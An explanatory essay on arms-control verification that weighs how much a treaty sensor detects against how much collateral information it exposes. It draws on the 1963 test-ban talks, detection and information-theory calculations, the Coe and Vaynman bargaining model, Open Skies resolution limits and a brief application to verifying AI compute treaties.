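# Trade-off between sensor intrusiveness and detection confidence in verification

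## What is being traded when a treaty limits a sensor?

Arms-control treaties often allow one state to place instruments or inspectors on another state's territory to check that the other is complying. Instruments that do this well tend to pick up other things too, such as the position of a missile base or the workings of a factory. Negotiators therefore argue about how capable the instruments may be, and sometimes settle on ones that are deliberately less capable than engineers could build.

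The talks that led to the nuclear test ban of 1963 ran into an early version of this problem. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Sound, radio waves or radioactive debris would reveal a distant explosion in the atmosphere or under water. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, and seismographs could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the site of doubtful events. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three such inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. In a letter included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had already come down from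 about twenty and that the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve".

The two sides did not agree on the number of inspections. They also disagreed over the size of the area open to inspection, the nationality of the inspectors and the kinds of event that would justify a visit, according to the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a narrower treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (Article I, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Underground tests remained legal unless their radioactive debris crossed a border. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) counts more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next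 thirty years.

The two sides were four visits a year apart. The Soviets said they worried about espionage, and the Americans worried about a hidden test. Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, thought in July 1962 that Khrushchev feared inspectors would locate his missiles, and that he wanted even more to hide how weak he was (the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints the cable). Washington could not be sure of this. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought it possible that Khrushchev did not want a ban at all, or that domestic politics constrained him (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*). Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures seven and three were each a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept; no seismologist had derived either one. The technical part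 of the judgment also turned out to be too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wished in 1963.

### Detection on one side, exposure on the other

Verification means establishing whether the parties to a treaty comply with it. In the test-ban talks, this meant using a network of seismographs to detect suspicious tremors, then visiting the places where the seismograph readings left doubt. The host state is the one whose territory or facility the sensor operates in. The monitoring state uses the sensor to check compliance, though an international body acting for several states may take its place. For an inspection in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, the Soviet Union would have been the host state and the United States the monitoring state; for one in Nevada, the roles would have been reversed.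 Under a reciprocal treaty, each government bargains in both roles at once, and would presumably like the sensors it uses abroad to reveal more than the ones it hosts.

Detection probability is the chance that a violation of a given size raises an alarm within a given time, and it depends on that size. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, Western delegates estimated that existing seismographic stations could detect and identify 5 per cent of events of one kiloton or more (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), 50 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and 90 per cent of events of twenty kilotons or more. Two American physicists calculated that reaching 90 per cent at one kiloton would take some 650 stations around the world, which the head of the Soviet delegation indicated was unacceptable. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations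 and ten ships to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons.

That plan would have left a tenth of the five-kiloton events unexplained. According to Richards and Zavales, Soviet experts put the remainder at 20 events a year and American experts at 100. A crude calculation shows why the number mattered to the dispute over inspections. Suppose one of 20 unexplained events is a secret test and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Seven visits give them a 35 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and three visits 15 per cent. With 100 unexplained events, the chances fall to 7 and 3 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious events first, but the value of a visit still depends heavily on how many events the seismographs have already explained. A better instrument can therefore make up for fewer inspections.

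The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that raise an alarm. Even a low rate is a problem when innocent events greatly outnumber violations. Shea's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* describes how American sensors registered hundreds of seismic events in the Soviet Union every year, of which only a dozen or so were nuclear tests. If there were 500 earthquakes a year and analysts mistook 2 per cent of them for explosions, they would raise ten false alarms, almost one for each real test.

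A false alarm can also do political damage long after scientists have corrected it. In August 1997, American newspapers reported that Russia might have set off a nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) shows that the event was a small undersea earthquake more than 100 km from the site. One sign was the strength of its shear waves relative to the first waves to arrive. This ratio is higher for earthquakes than for explosions because earthquakes involve shearing along a fault, and scientists could compare the event with earlier Russian tests recorded at the same station in Finland. More than a month later, several senior American policymakers either did not know of the seismologists' consensus or still maintained that the event was ambiguous.

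A monitoring state can always catch more violations by raising an alarm on weaker evidence, but then it accuses more innocent hosts. To catch more violations while making fewer false accusations, it needs better measurements, which the host state fears.

The host state fears exposing collateral information, which is whatever a sensor reveals beyond whether the state complies. An inspector who travels to the site of a tremor may pass an airfield on the way. A harder case, which Kennedy conceded in a letter to Khrushchev of December 1962, is a suspicious event that coincides with a highly sensitive defence installation (Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Intrusiveness is how much collateral information a monitoring measure exposes, and how damaging that exposure is to the host state. It depends on the place as much as on the instrument. Wiesner pointed out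 that 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, a remote chain with no important military installations. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that inspectors could use only in the Kuriles. He reckoned this would deter secret testing about as well as five inspections anywhere, while compromising Soviet secrecy much less.

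Wiesner's scheme worked on paper because most of the earthquakes and most of the secrets were in different places. Often, though, the information a monitor needs overlaps with what the monitored state wants to keep secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is severe when a small increase in monitoring exposes large vulnerabilities and mild when it exposes few. Limiting a sensor can protect only information that the monitoring state does not need, so engineers cannot remove some of this trade-off. For example, if a treaty requires a state to disclose where its bases are, the list that proves compliance is also a list of targets.

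### Properties that a treaty can limit

A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on what a sensor can measure. Negotiators can place one on several properties:

- Spatial resolution, the smallest detail that an image separates. A coarse photograph may show that an aircraft stands on a runway without showing what hangs under its wings. The Open Skies Treaty, which opens its members' territory to observation flights, sets ceilings of this kind.
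- Energy or spectral resolution, the fineness with which a sensor separates radiation of neighbouring energies or light of neighbouring colours. A simple counter shows that a container is radioactive. An instrument that sorts gamma rays by energy can also show which isotopes are inside.
- Sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz). A sensor cannot reliably follow fluctuations faster than half its sampling rate. An electricity meter with one reading an hour shows when a factory is working but not what its machines do from second to second.
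- Field of view, the area or the part of a facility that the sensor covers. Kennedy's letter asked for freedom to inspect a "limited designated area" and accepted security precautions on the way there.
- The list of things the sensor can recognise. A chemical analyser that carries reference patterns only for banned substances will not name the ingredients of a firm's new drug.
- When it runs. A camera that records only while a particular door is open captures little of the ordinary working day.
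- What it stores or reports. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a data centre that distributes seismic measurements to governments but may not state whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion. The United States was among the countries that insisted on this, Sykes reports. Here the restriction leaves judgment to governments and protects no secret, but a similar rule could confine a detailed measurement to the inside of a device and let out only a yes or a no.

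These limits protect the host state to different degrees. A ceiling on resolution, sampling rate or field of view keeps the sensor from acquiring the information. A limit on what the sensor reports leaves the full measurement inside the device, at least for a moment, so the host state has to trust the device.

### Why a promise not to look is weaker

The simplest protection would be for the monitoring state to install a capable sensor and promise to ignore whatever does not concern the treaty. Kennedy offered something close to this when he assured Khrushchev that he would not let inspection become mixed up with a desire for other information about the Soviet Union. His envoy Averell Harriman repeated the assurance in Moscow in July 1963. Khrushchev compared it to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, much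 as a host state sends escorts with inspectors. Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head (Harriman, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*).

Khrushchev had a point. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. A promise also binds only the people who make it, and the data may outlast them. Daley adds that the host state must consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with future analytical tools. Limiting the sensor avoids these risks for any data it is prevented from collecting.

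A limit on what a sensor measures protects the host state only if the host can confirm that the limit is real. A camera with a blurred lens may look the same from outside as one with a sharp lens. The treaty therefore needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The parties must be able to set a sensor's precision and scope at the negotiated level, and the monitoring state must be able to prove that the sensor stays there. Proving this may force the monitoring state to disclose how its equipment works.

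In the same conversation in which he refused every inspection, Khrushchev said that he would still accept "black boxes", automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. A seismograph records only the movement of the ground, whereas an inspector could also photograph a missile. The offer fits the idea that a host state will accept a narrow instrument where it will not accept a person, although this is only one case and Khrushchev may have had other reasons. The United States, as the monitoring state, saw limited value in the offer. Kennedy had complained that the first sites Moscow proposed were outside the most earthquake-prone areas, where the boxes would have been most useful for identifying earthquakes. Khrushchev then agreed to move two of the stations, but Wiesner still advised that the boxes would add relatively little to the system.

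If a suspicion arises later, the monitoring state also cannot go back and examine detail that a limit kept the sensor from recording. A limit may also leave the sensor unable to detect a class of violations, and a violator may exploit that gap. Critics of the test ban feared that someone would do so by setting off a bomb in an underground cavity large enough to muffle the shock.

### Computing for artificial intelligence

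A treaty on AI computing would raise the same problem inside data centres. The proposals mostly concern training, which adjusts an AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and less often inference, which runs the finished model to produce outputs. The size of a training run is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance, and submit to monitoring, any training run above a set amount of computation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also considers rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and expects the users of those chips to object that verification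 could expose their data and software to spies. The objection has force because one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who measures how busy the chips are and how they exchange data could therefore learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, or how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host state check the separation. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such channels to withstand a hostile state.

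## How can one work out whether an acceptable sensor setting exists?

An acceptable setting exists if the weakest setting that would reassure the monitoring state reveals no more than the host state would accept. To find out, one has to estimate how detection probability changes with the sensor's setting, how much collateral information leaks at each setting, and how much detection the monitoring state would require and how much leakage the host state would accept. The first estimate is mostly textbook statistics. The two governments' limits depend on what each could gain by breaking the agreement, and estimates of them are much less certain.

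### How detection improves with a better sensor

In a simple model, a sensor returns one number for each object it measures, such as the length of a crate leaving a factory. Measurements are never exact, so the readings scatter. They form a bell curve around some average if the host state complies, and around a higher average if it violates the treaty. The standard deviation measures how widely a curve spreads, with about two thirds of the readings falling within one standard deviation of the average. In this model both curves have the same spread, and d is the distance between their averages, counted in standard deviations. When d is small, the curves overlap and many readings could have come from either.

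The monitoring state raises an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. To hold the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, it has to put the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the compliant average, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The violating readings centre on a point d standard deviations above the compliant average. The share of them that passes the threshold is

detection probability = Φ(d − 1.645),

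where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. With d = 2 this is Φ(0.355), or 64 per cent.

| d | Detection probability | Gain over the row above | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – | 95% |
| 1 | 26% | 21 points | 74% |
| 2 | 64% | 38 points | 36% |
| 3 | 91% | 27 points | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 8 points | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 1 point | under 0.1% |

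As the sensor improves, detection rises at an increasing rate until d = 1.645, where it reaches 50 per cent, and at a decreasing rate after that. Beyond d = 4 it barely improves. The later steps can still matter if a single missed violation would be a disaster, since going from d = 3 to d = 4 cuts the misses from nine in a hundred to one. Detection also depends on the false-alarm rate. If the monitoring state wants only 1 per cent of compliant readings to raise an alarm, detection at d = 3 falls from 91 to 75 per cent.

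Halving a sensor's error doubles d only if that error is the sole cause of the scatter, and usually the host's ordinary activity varies too. Suppose a violation raises the reading by 10 units and ordinary activity varies with a standard deviation of 5. With a sensor error of 10 units, the combined spread is √(10² + 5²), or about 11, and the chance of detection is 23 per cent. Cutting the error to 5 units raises that chance to 41 per cent. Even a perfect sensor would raise it only to 64 per cent, because the ordinary variation remains. To do better, the monitoring state would have to measure something else or combine many readings over time. In such a case the host state has a good argument against a very precise instrument, because the last increments of precision expose more while hardly improving detection.

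The calculation assumes that readings follow bell curves, which real readings may not, and that the violation does not change in response to the sensor. A violator who knows about the sensor will try to make forbidden activity resemble permitted activity, which brings the two averages closer together. The relevant d is therefore the one for the best disguise a violator could manage, which may be much smaller than the d for a careless violation.

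### What the readings give away

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much a reading reduces an observer's uncertainty about something else. Its unit is the bit. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If a hangar may hold any of eight types of aircraft and all are equally likely, an observer needs three bits to learn which type is inside. A sensor that shows only whether the aircraft is large or small, where four types are large and four small, supplies one bit and leaves two bits of uncertainty. In symbols,

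I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where X is the secret, Y is the reading, H(X) is the observer's uncertainty before the reading and H(X|Y) the average uncertainty after it. Errors reduce the amount. If the sensor mistakes large for small, or small for large, one time in ten, it supplies about 0.53 bits.

This measure is useful to a host state because of a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. If an analyst computes a result Z from the reading Y alone, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Software may find a pattern that a human analyst overlooked, but it cannot recover anything about the secret that the reading did not contain. Making the reading coarse before anyone records it therefore limits what even future analysts can infer from it.

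One can also compare leakage with detection. Suppose the sensor in the table also picks up, with the same error, a second quantity that the host state wants to hide, and that this quantity follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the shift a violation would cause. Each reading then leaks ½ log₂(1 + d²) bits about it, which is 0.5 bits at d = 1, 1.7 bits at d = 3 and 2.0 bits at d = 4. Doubling the precision from d = 4 to d = 8 adds less than one percentage point of detection but another bit of leakage. Because leakage in this example keeps growing without limit after detection levels off, there is reason to put a capability limit near that point.

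The damage to the host state may not grow smoothly with the number of bits. As an aerial photograph sharpens, an observer first sees that something stands beside a road, then that it is a vehicle, then that it is a tank, and finally what equipment it carries. Between those points, the extra bits mostly describe edges and shadows that interest no one. The harm therefore jumps wherever a new kind of recognition becomes possible. A limit just below a jump protects the host much more than one just above it, although detection may differ little between the two. The jumps can shift, however, because better software may recognise a vehicle in a photograph that used to be too coarse.

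The number of bits in a secret also doesn't measure its value. Whether a country has nearly run out of ammunition is a single bit that might be very valuable to an enemy, while a detailed record of the cracks in a runway could take up millions of bits and be worthless.

The leakage of one sensor does not show what an adversary will know after adding other sources. Suppose two hangars each hold either a fighter or a bomber, with equal probability, and an instrument reports only whether the two aircraft are of the same type. On its own, the report gives no information about which aircraft is in the first hangar. But if a spy has seen inside the second hangar, the report reveals what is in the first. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the spy's knowledge did not come from the instrument. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* raises a related worry about artificial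 intelligence. A host state used to have a reasonable idea of which details it had to hide. If its adversary can combine many sources automatically, the host can no longer tell which harmless-looking detail will reveal a secret when combined with others. It may then refuse a sensor that leaks very little, and that refusal could be rational.

### When can two governments agree?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a game between two states to study whether governments will sign an agreement. Neither a detection probability nor a number of bits can settle that question.

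One state, the host, could arm itself, and the other, the monitoring state, fears that it will. They are dividing something that both want, such as territory or influence. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division or ends the game with a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer also ends the game in conflict. After accepting, the host may secretly invest in arming, which costs something and has a small chance of success in each period. Success becomes visible at once, because the host will use its new strength to demand a better division. A failed attempt stays hidden unless monitoring detects it, which is more likely if the host is open.

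What the monitoring state learns from the host's openness may improve its own prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen the host's. Without a deal, the host therefore stays closed and arms, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or responds with an action that also hurts itself. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the host stays closed in this case because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the monitoring state already expects.

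Under a deal, the host refrains from arming and the monitoring state offers it a better division in return. For such a deal to last, the host must expect to lose by cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, k is the cost of the attempt, and τ is the probability that monitoring detects a failed attempt. G is how much better off the host would be newly armed than caught and punished. S is the surplus the two states together save by avoiding punishment and conflict. The monitoring state can offer the host at most S as a reward for complying, because if it offered more, it would do better without the deal. The left side of the inequality is the reward a cheat can expect to forfeit, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

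In an invented example, the chance of success is one in ten, the cost is 2, the surplus is 20 and the gain from arming is 130. The condition becomes (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20 ≥ 11, so the minimum detection probability is 50 per cent. If the gain from arming were only 85, the minimum would be 25 per cent. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman argue that limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because secret extra weapons would change the balance of power less.

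If the monitoring state can reach the minimum level of transparency with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make a deal without any sensor on the host's territory, called a closed deal in the model. Otherwise they need an open deal, which must meet a second condition. The host could expel the inspectors and start arming, and the monitoring state could use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. The deal holds only if the combined value of these two options does not exceed the total value of keeping the peace. More transparency makes the monitoring state's option more tempting, so this condition sets a maximum level of transparency.

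An open deal exists if the minimum monitoring needed to keep the host from cheating is no higher than the maximum that does not tempt the monitoring state to exploit what it sees. If the minimum is higher, every level of monitoring lets the host cheat, creates that temptation, or both. The monitoring state cannot bind itself to resist the temptation, a problem Khrushchev compared to trusting a cat to leave bacon alone.

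Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness brought no military disadvantage, a deal would always exist, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. The proof assumes that each period is short, so that little arming can happen before the monitoring state reacts. This assumption fits battleships, which took years to build, better than a weapon that a state could assemble in a few days. The basic model also has no false alarms. A modest rate of false alarms would not change its results much, but a high rate makes deals harder to sustain, since the monitoring state may punish a host that has complied.

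The model makes two simplifications that matter for sensors. First, it has a single setting, openness, and raising it brings more detection and at least as much exposure. An actual sensor has several settings, and two combinations with equal detection may expose very different things, so a different design might satisfy both sides even if no value of one setting does. Second, the model assumes that both governments know all the quantities in it and are uncertain only about whether the host is arming.

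### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with three bodies of historical evidence. The first concerns efforts to verify that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup.

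Inspectors most needed to see the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss whether accepting a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

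The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that fear of exposure shaped Iraq's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that, without this fear, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. American officials largely failed to see how much the inspections threatened Saddam, and took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The model assumes that such misjudgements of the host's motives do not occur. Coe and Vaynman also treat the campaign against Saddam largely as a means of ending his weapons programmes. If some American leaders wanted to remove him anyway, even perfect inspections might not have satisfied them.

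The interwar evidence is stronger in one respect, because it compares different weapons among the same states. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships but did not provide for inspection. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, and conscription gave states trained reserves not counted in the standing army, so spies could not establish a state's full military strength.

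The Allies closely supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. Britain nevertheless opposed inspection of its own forces. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's promise under the Locarno treaty to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

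These documents clearly show that the British government saw the trade-off and acted on it. However, the British fear does not exactly match the model. Britain feared that France, its partner, would lose faith in a guarantee, whereas in the model the monitoring state uses the secret against the host. Inspections also raised political problems that no sensor could have fixed. France wanted them to keep Germany militarily inferior, and it is hard to see Germany consenting to that for long. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman consider whether states simply tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They find little sign of this in the British and American records, where delegations could not even agree which weapons were offensive.

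In a 1951 estimate, CIA analysts recognised that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. They expected the United States to gain more collateral information overall, because Soviet society was closed, but thought the Soviet Union would gain heavily in atomic research.

Coe and Vaynman then compare two negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks led to agreements in 1972 that relied on satellites for verification. By then satellites could reliably count launch silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves, and the negotiators limited what the satellites could count. This choice fits the theory closely,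 but the timing is less conclusive because, as they note in the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union in an inferior position. By 1972 its arsenal had grown a great deal, which gave Moscow a separate reason to agree.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are the most relevant to sensors. Satellites could lose track of these missiles' mobile launchers, so a ban needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast-cereal factory. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed much narrower access, and the Americans accepted that they might miss some violations. At a Soviet plant that made a permitted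 missile resembling a banned one, they installed an X-ray sensor designed to tell the two apart and reveal little else.

This case supports the idea that a better design can open up a range of acceptable settings where none seemed to exist, but it does not show how much the sensor contributed. In the same period, Mikhail Gorbachev's government concluded that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, partly to hide disorder and incompetence in the armed forces. Soviet negotiators then proposed access inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans were asking for. Some of these proposals may have been bluffs, but the change of leadership seems to have raised the level of intrusion the Soviets would accept at least as much as the engineering did.

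All three bodies of evidence also lack any measurement of the minimum or the maximum. Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials wrote and said, sometimes in memoirs published after the outcome, and knowing that the talks failed makes it easy to judge the trade-off severe. The arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which indicates how much was at stake but not how much of that spending better monitoring would have prevented. The records are convincing evidence that fear of exposure was a serious obstacle in all three settings, but weaker evidence that it was the decisive obstacle in each.

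### What moves the minimum and the maximum

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* extends the theory to monitoring technology and identifies three factors. One is how much a state can observe from outside the host's territory. Better satellites allow more treaties to do without sensors there. For treaties that still need sensors, better satellites can also raise the maximum intrusiveness the host will accept. For example, once commercial satellites have photographed a military base, an inspection no longer reveals its location. The benefit is smaller if the host knows exactly what the satellites can detect. In 1979 the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of its reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress questioned whether satellites could still verify the second strategic arms treaty.

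Demonstrable control over a sensor's limits also matters, mainly for the maximum. A camera that engineers can build at several fixed resolutions allows more control than one that comes in a single version. A human inspector allows less, because the host can decide where she goes and how long she stays, and can confiscate her notes, but cannot check what she remembers. Control is easier to demonstrate with an old and widely understood instrument, since both governments know what it can do and the monitoring state reveals little by explaining it. It is harder to demonstrate with analysis by artificial intelligence, because states guard their algorithms and cannot always explain the results.

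The remaining factor, concealment, can make an acceptable setting either more or less likely to exist. If the host gets better at disguising violations, d shrinks and the monitoring state needs a stronger sensor. But the host can tolerate a stronger sensor if it gets better at hiding unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment before a visit. Most new concealment techniques probably have both effects, and the article leaves open which would be greater. Its predictions about particular technologies are reasoned guesses, with little experience so far to check them against.

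What a treaty limits matters as much as the sensor. An acceptable setting is more likely to exist if forbidden activity is easy to tell from permitted activity, because d is large even for a crude instrument. It is also more likely if the technology has few other uses, because inspectors who look at it will see little else of importance. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants, whereas a small team could do the weapons work quickly at any one of many military bases and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. The ban on weapons work would therefore need more intrusive monitoring, in more sensitive places.

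A technology's military and civilian uses can be hard to tell apart even when close inspection would expose few other secrets, and the reverse can also be true. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so monitors have to look closely. But such plants are separate from most of a country's army, navy and industry, and many states have let international inspectors into them. Naval shipyards are full of secrets, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so monitors in the 1920s did not need to go inside the yards.

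Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s, satellites also served so many military and commercial purposes that close inspection would have exposed a great deal of sensitive information. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit such weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. Poor political relations were also an obstacle for much of that period, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspection could disclose too much.

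### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A treaty bans one type of missile and permits another. A factory that makes the permitted type ships each missile in a closed canister, which passes a gauge that measures the dimensions of what is inside. Negotiators can choose the gauge's error, which is the same for every dimension.

The banned missile is longer than the permitted one. The monitoring state wants to detect at least 50 per cent of banned missiles, the minimum in the calculation above, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Whether 50 per cent would be adequate in a real treaty is a political question. The permitted missile comes in two equally common versions, one of which has a fitting 10 cm wider than the other, and the host state does not want anyone to know which version is in a canister. It will accept the gauge if the best possible guess at the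 version would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Detection follows the formula given earlier, with d equal to the difference in length divided by the error. The best way to guess the version is to put a dividing line midway between the two widths, 5 cm from each, which gives the right answer with probability Φ(5/error).

| Error of the gauge | Detection if the banned missile is 60 cm longer | Detection if it is 12 cm longer | Chance of guessing the version |
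|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 26% | 7% | 53% |
| 30 cm | 64% | 11% | 57% |
| 20 cm | 91% | 15% | 60% |
| 15 cm | 99% | 20% | 63% |
| 10 cm | over 99% | 33% | 69% |
| 5 cm | over 99% | 77% | 84% |

If the banned missile is 60 cm longer, any sensor error between about 9.5 and 36 cm satisfies both states. The host would prefer a larger error within that range and the monitoring state a smaller one, but there is little reason to reduce the error below 15 cm, which is enough to detect 99 per cent of violations. With an error of 10 cm, the sensor leaks only about 0.16 bits per canister.

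If the banned missile is only 12 cm longer than the permitted one, the monitoring state needs an error of 7.3 cm or less, but the host insists on at least 9.5 cm, so no setting satisfies both. The secret and each government's tolerance are the same as before. The range of acceptable settings has disappeared because the two missiles are now too close in length.

The negotiators could still look for an agreement by changing something other than the error. If a metal sleeve hid the fitting from the gauge, and the host could check that it did, the gauge could measure length to within 5 cm without revealing anything about the version. They could also try to make cheating less rewarding. With an error of 10 cm, the gauge detects 33 per cent of banned missiles, which by the inequality above would be enough if the gain from arming fell from 130 to about 99.

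In practice, neither government would readily reveal its true limits. A host state has an incentive to exaggerate the damage a sensor would do, and a monitoring state has an incentive to exaggerate how much detection it needs. Some stated positions are not serious. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them. A gap between opening positions, such as the 1963 gap between three and seven inspections a year, is therefore poor evidence that no acceptable setting exists.

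## How did the Open Skies negotiators choose their resolution limits?

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and record what is below. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating it in Ottawa in February 1990. They disagreed about which sensors the aircraft could carry, who would provide the aircraft, and where and how often they could fly. Two years later they signed a treaty that set a numerical limit on the resolution of each type of sensor.

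President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test how far Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness went (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, *Open Skies*, 2004). Open Skies would also expose the whole United States to observation, whereas earlier agreements had let Soviet inspectors into only a few American sites. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough warning, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk.

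### What each side wanted on board

At a second conference, in Budapest in the spring of 1990, the Western states proposed sensors including ordinary and electronic cameras, several kinds of infrared sensor, radar, magnetometers, gravity meters and air samplers. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres, which is longer than most military vehicles.

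Moscow had long feared that inspection flights would be a cover for spying. In talks on military exercises in the mid-1980s, the Soviets had insisted on using the host's own aircraft, because a visiting aircraft could carry equipment to survey installations unrelated to the inspection. They also knew that Western sensors were better. American satellites had carried electronic detectors since the 1970s, while most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s. If every state could fly its best sensors, NATO would learn more from the flights than the Soviet Union would.

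A ceiling on resolution reduces the advantage of the side with better sensors. The negotiators added two other rules with a similar effect. Every sensor has to be commercially available to all members, and any member can obtain copies of the images from any flight. The Soviet Union had pressed from the beginning for equal access to the images, though not every delegation welcomed the idea.

In August 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the set of sensors should work in all weathers. This secured a place for synthetic aperture radar, the only sensor that could do so. It builds an image from radio echoes collected along the flight path, so it works at night and through cloud. The parties eventually settled on a radar resolution of 3 metres, which was much sharper than the Soviet offer, but Dunay and colleagues consider it too coarse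 to detect individual land vehicles reliably. Detecting them was the main job, and it fell to the optical cameras.

The Western states also insisted on thermal infrared sensors, which record the heat that objects give off, because northern Russia has little daylight in winter. The negotiators chose a simple type, the line scanner. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty (1992) explains that more sophisticated infrared systems might have caused technology transfer problems. Russia objected to a general category of electronic imaging sensors, so the parties created a narrower one for video cameras.

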